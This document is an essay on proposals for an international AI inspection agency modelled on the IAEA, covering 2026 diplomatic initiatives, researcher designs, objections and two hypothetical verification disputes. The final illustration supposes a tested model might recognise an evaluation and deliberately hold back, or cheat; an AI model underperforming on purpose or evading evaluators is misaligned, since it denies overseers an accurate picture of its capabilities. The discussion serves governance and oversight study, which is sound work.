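The best-known early proposal was *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like an IAEA eventually. Once a project passed some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority could inspect its systems, require audits and restrict how widely the developer released them. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

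Altman returned to the idea in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi, where he said the world might need a body like the IAEA that could react quickly to events. Dawn reported that 86 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that listed voluntary initiatives but no concrete commitment to regulate.

The idea became a diplomatic proposal on 21 September 2026, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) invites UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to A News. However, enabling verification is weaker than carrying it out,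 and the wording leaves open whether the institution would have its own inspectors. The leaders who signed that day came from 20 countries and the European Commission, but none came from the United States or China.

Those two governments agreed that week to hold separate talks, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither side would gain a right to check what the other told it. Bessent also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US,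 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement, so an inspector would not know exactly what to verify.

The UN and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* describes the summit's goal as shared principles and methods that each country could adapt. The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Many countries would struggle to adapt even shared principles and methods. A UN envoy said rich countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents, while low-income countries have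 six.

Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The IAEA's technical help gives countries a reason to accept its inspectors, and access to computing could similarly encourage countries to join an AI agency and accept inspection.

A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 group of large economies to agree on an AI compact at its November 2027 summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out his four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage risk, and public benefit. By early December nobody had settled what form the compact would take. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων»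 για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles.

| Initiative | Scientific assessment | Standards | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, 2023 | Not the main purpose | Safety standards for the largest projects | Yes, above a threshold |
| Norwegian and Finnish call | Wider access to expertise and trusted evaluation | Yes | "Enable verification", undefined |
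| US–China dialogue | Exchange of testing practices | None | None |
| Bridgetown framework | Shared methods of evaluation | Principles for countries to adapt | "Oversight", undefined |
| Manchester compact | Independent experts | Technical proposals from the UK's AI Security Institute | Experts would assess companies, with powers undecided |

Only the earliest proposal in the table clearly includes inspectors. Governments have found it easier to agree on assessment and standards, which do not require them to admit anyone to a data centre. The UN has at least kept those two tasks apart. According to the UN, Guterres said in Geneva earlier in 2026 that its scientific panel would supply evidence and a separate dialogue among governments would supply direction. This resembles the division between the IAEA's Secretariat and its Board, except that the panel does not take its own measurements.

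Separating standard-setting from inspection may also matter, because an agency that wrote the safety standard would find it awkward to report that a model had met it and was still dangerous.

### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have worked out the powers of such an agency in much more detail than governments have. The researchers' designs differ in what the agency would be for, what it could see, and what would happen after an unfavorable report.

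| Proposal | Mandate | Access | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certify that a country's own regulation of civilian AI meets an international standard | To the national system of oversight, not to each company | Members restrict trade with countries that lack a certificate |
| Belfield | Harmonise and monitor national rules, backed by a treaty on chips | Mostly through national regulators | A country without a certified system may not import advanced chips |
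| Scholefield and colleagues | Audit models, security and management above a computing threshold | Through an international network of safety institutes | The network may pause development if the risk is unacceptable |
| Scher and colleagues | Limit the size of training runs and stop dangerous research | Tracking of chips and checks on their use | Training above the limit is a breach |

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a system modeled on civil aviation, where international auditors check each country's aviation authority rather than each airline. A country that lost its certificate could no longer sell AI-dependent goods to member countries, and they could refuse to sell it chips. Because national regulators would inspect the companies, foreign inspectors would not need access to a model's secret weights. But the system would settle few factual disputes.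 If one government accused another's leading company of an illegal training run, a certificate would show that the country had a competent regulator, but not whether that regulator had investigated the accusation or had wanted to find a violation.

Haydn Belfield's *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (2025) combines an IAEA for AI with a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules, and a Secure Chips Agreement would keep advanced chips from any country whose rules the agency had not certified. The threat of losing chips would give governments a strong and immediate reason to cooperate, and denying chips would not require the Security Council's approval. However, the penalty is weakest against the countries with the most advanced AI. The United States could hardly lose access to chips that its own companies design,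 and China is building a chip industry that would let it manage without imports.

The proposed treaties based on computing power are the best suited to inspection because they contain a number to check. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give one network of institutes both the job of auditing a model and the power to halt it. This would be fast, but it would give up the IAEA's separation between establishing facts and acting on them, and a company facing a halt that could cost it billions would have a strong reason to attack the audit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes stricter limits on training under a coalition led by the United States and China. It makes verification central because it assumes that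 the members will not trust one another. It also depends on those two governments, which have so far agreed only to talk.

### The case for trying

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, makes a good case for an agency and is frank about its limits. He says it needs access and credibility. Access means that it would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect them, check that no chips have gone missing and audit the models there. Credibility would come from rigorous methods, an international staff and a strict focus on facts.

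His main argument is that governments already agree on more than they seem to. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or biological weapons to become easy to make. Rivals could therefore accept a short list of minimum rules even if they dislike each other. If each could see that the others were following the rules, none would have to abandon caution for fear of falling behind.

The case for inspection is strongest when a government wrongly believes its rival has started a huge secret AI project. That government may start its own project in response, and an inspector could prevent this by reporting what the rival's facility actually contains. If the rival has started such a project, inspection only gives earlier warning, which is useful but doesn't stop either government.

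Writing during the bombing of Iran, Brundage drew the lesson that an agency can be right about the facts and still fail to prevent a war. He overstated the agreement on those facts when he claimed that nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions, since Iran disputed several of them.

### The objections, with the replies

**Who would enforce an AI agency's findings?** Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that international agencies depend on the great powers for enforcement, and cites two chemical weapons cases. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures at the Security Council. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official OPCW investigation followed.

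Restrictions on trade and chips are the best reply, because a group of willing countries could impose them without a UN vote. Wasil thinks verification is worth having even when enforcement fails, since it gives governments reliable information. He also sets a more modest aim than permanent control, because an agreement that held for ten years would give researchers that long to learn how to build advanced AI safely. These replies don't help much if the United States or China is the violator.

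**The Trump administration has rejected the idea.** President Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. The Democrats had won control of Congress, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Congress also cannot negotiate a treaty on the president's behalf.

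Supporters can answer that the same administration has opened a dialogue with China on testing and incidents, so it may object mainly to global bodies, not to every kind of agreement. Wiblin adds that tighter export controls on chips, which both parties favour, would give the United States more leverage if it ever wanted a treaty with China. For now, though, the administration still objects, and an agency without the United States could write standards and test any model that is free to download, but could enter the leading American companies only if they invited it.

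Vadim Kozyulin, a Russian arms-control specialist, is among those who doubt the nuclear comparison because AI spreads too easily. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and rare equipment, whereas anyone can copy a trained model, and open-weight models are already on computers worldwide.

Brundage replies that AI hardware is easier to watch than the nuclear supply chain. There are nine nuclear powers, but the supply chain for advanced chips has only one TSMC and one ASML. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that two countries and a small number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to dpa-AFX. He meant this as a warning, but that concentration would also make inspection manageable.

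This answers the objection only for the largest projects and for a limited time. Brundage concedes that it may be feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top hundred or thousand. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve that number each year. After five years it would take about 3,000 chips, so the agency would have to watch far more buildings to give the same assurance.

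**The companies would end up running it.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Companies are also close to the diplomacy. AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch of ten principles for AI in London on 4 December, which grew out of an earlier meeting between technology leaders and King Charles.

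Some companies have asked for rules that would restrict them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, these include independent testing, a government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's. The same article quotes a member of Congress who considers this too weak and wants a ban on AI that humans cannot control. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposes it. Staffing is a harder problem, because the people best able to test advanced models mostly work for the few companies that make them, and may own their shares. The IAEA can find independent experts more easily because nuclear engineers train in dozens of countries. An AI agency would at least need public funding, limits on shareholding, and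 a delay before its inspectors could take jobs with the companies they had inspected.

**Diplomacy is too slow.** The IAEA's Statute took effect more than three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech in December 1953, and the agency gained its wider inspection duties only with the treaty of 1970. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute believes, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for his summit. If the computing used to train leading models doubles every six months, as Ansari reports, it will have roughly quadrupled by the time the leaders meet.

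Governments can begin without a treaty, however. In Paris on 9 November, governments and large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The IAEA also began with optional safeguards, which gave it trained inspectors and tested procedures by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty made inspection compulsory.

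An agency that started work sooner could still be too slow to respond to violations. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the time the country would need to make a bomb, once it decided to, at about a year. Brundage compares this with the equivalent for AI and thinks that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or minutes, though he is unsure. No visiting inspector could respond in that time, so an agency would need instruments that work continuously, or AI auditors that both sides trust. Nobody knows yet whether such auditors are possible.

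### Illustration: a training run above the limit

The next two disputes are hypothetical. The countries, figures and agency are invented, and no treaty sets out the procedure. In both, the United States, China and most other countries have agreed to ban training any model with more than 10^26 operations. An agency with a multinational staff inspects, and a board of governments decides.

Suppose Country A declares a data centre with 50,000 chips. It states that over 100 days the chips used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 9 × 10^25 to serve customers. Country B alleges that much of the customer work was actually training, which took the model over the limit. This claim is about something inspectors can measure, so it meets the first condition.

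The treaty gives inspectors a legal right to enter declared sites at short notice, so A would breach it by refusing them access. B says its accusation rests on an intercepted message, which it will not show to anyone. The inspectors treat B's claim as a reason to look but give it no weight as evidence.

They start with the site's total. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second,

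**50,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations per second × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 operations**

The power sensor readings match this figure to within 5 per cent, and so does A's declaration, whose two entries add up to 1.7 × 10^26. The margin of error could hide 0.85 × 10^25 operations. To break the limit, A would have needed another 2 × 10^25 on top of the declared training. At least 1.15 × 10^25 of that would have to be falsely declared as customer work, which is about 13 per cent of the customer work A declared.

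The inspectors can test for this by choosing pieces of customer work at random, running them again and checking that the results match. If 13 per cent of the work is false, 22 equal-sized pieces give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. They also repeat a few randomly chosen intervals of the training. All the results match. (Checking customer work means handling customers' private data, so the machine that does the comparison should report only whether the results agree.)

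A laboratory in another country should repeat the test on equipment that neither A nor the agency controls alone. This isn't possible yet, because engineers have not built a computer cluster that two rival governments both trust with a model's weights. The second team therefore has to work in A's building on A's machines. Its result is still useful, but B can object that A could have tampered with both tests in the same way.

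The inspectors could write in their report that they found no sign of training above the limit at the declared site, that their sampling had a 5 per cent chance of missing a violation of the smallest relevant size, and that they could draw no conclusions about sites A has not declared. Putting all three findings in one paragraph would make it harder for A to quote only the first part, as China did with the test-ban organisation's statement.

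The board then votes on whether A has complied. As at the IAEA, one body establishes the facts and another makes the decision. A wants the truth known because the evidence clears it, but B may not if it has been using the accusation to justify a large training run of its own.

With slightly different figures, the dispute would have stayed open. If A had declared 9.5 × 10^25 operations of training, another 0.5 × 10^25 would have taken it to the limit, and that is less than the sensors' margin of error. Inspectors could check every piece of customer work and still not exclude a violation. The treaty's drafters could allow for this by requiring much closer monitoring of any run at this site above about 9.15 × 10^25, the point beyond which the margin of error could hide a violation. No similar rule would work for a hidden data centre, because accounting at the declared one would not reveal it.

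### Illustration: a dangerous capability

In the second dispute, a company in Country A declares that its new model cannot take over the control system of an electricity grid, and Country B says it can. "Cannot" is too broad to test, so assume the treaty says that a model has this capability if it succeeds in more than one in twenty attempts at a standard simulated attack, within a fixed budget. This definition makes the claim partly measurable, because a success would count against the company but a failure would remain ambiguous.

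The treaty obliges A to make the company admit the inspectors, much as governments oblige nuclear plants to admit the IAEA. The inspectors need the model without its outer protections and enough computing power to train it further on the task. They hash the weights to confirm that every later test uses the same file. The inspectors have formal access, but the company will resist the extra training because a more dangerous version of its product could remain afterwards.

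The agency's team makes 40 attempts and all of them fail. This does not show that the model is below the treaty's 5 per cent threshold, since a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent could produce the same result. The team makes 20 more attempts, which also fail. The highest success rate consistent with all 60 failures is just below 5 per cent, provided that the model was performing at its full ability and that the team had set it up well.

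Then a second laboratory tests the same file with better tools and succeeds nine times out of 60. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would do that well only about three times in a thousand. At Fukushima the IAEA could exclude an outlying result, because laboratories measuring the same water should agree. Here the outlying result decides the case, because sixty failures by one team cannot disprove a real success by another. The agency only has to confirm that the successes were genuine and that the model did not cheat.

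Independent laboratories are therefore even more valuable than in nuclear work, but only if they take different approaches. Suppose each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding a method that works. Two teams working independently would both fail 16 per cent of the time. If they used the same published tools and made the same mistakes, both would fail 40 per cent of the time. The condition is only half met today, because the few teams capable of this work learn from one another and most are American or British.

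After the second laboratory's result, the agency can report that the model has the capability as the treaty defines it. Publishing the laboratory's method would help outsiders check the finding, but it would also help anyone who wanted to attack a power grid. The agency would have to keep the method secret and let a few approved experts from different countries repeat the test. Everyone else, including the company's customers, would have to trust those experts.

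The board can then require the company to restrict the model. The board must act quickly because the finding, strictly speaking, covers only the file that inspectors tested, and the company may release an updated version within weeks.

Suppose the second laboratory had also failed. The agency would report 120 failures and add that the model might succeed with other tools, or might have recognised the test and held back. The company would claim that the report cleared it and B would claim the opposite, each with some justification. The IAEA's Board can declare that inspectors are "not able to verify" a state's account, and this matters because most states never receive such a declaration. An AI agency would have to say the same about every model that passed its tests, so the phrase would not distinguish a suspicious developer from an honest one. The treaty would have to set in advance how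 many failed attempts are enough for release, and governments would have to accept that some models that met this standard would later prove dangerous.
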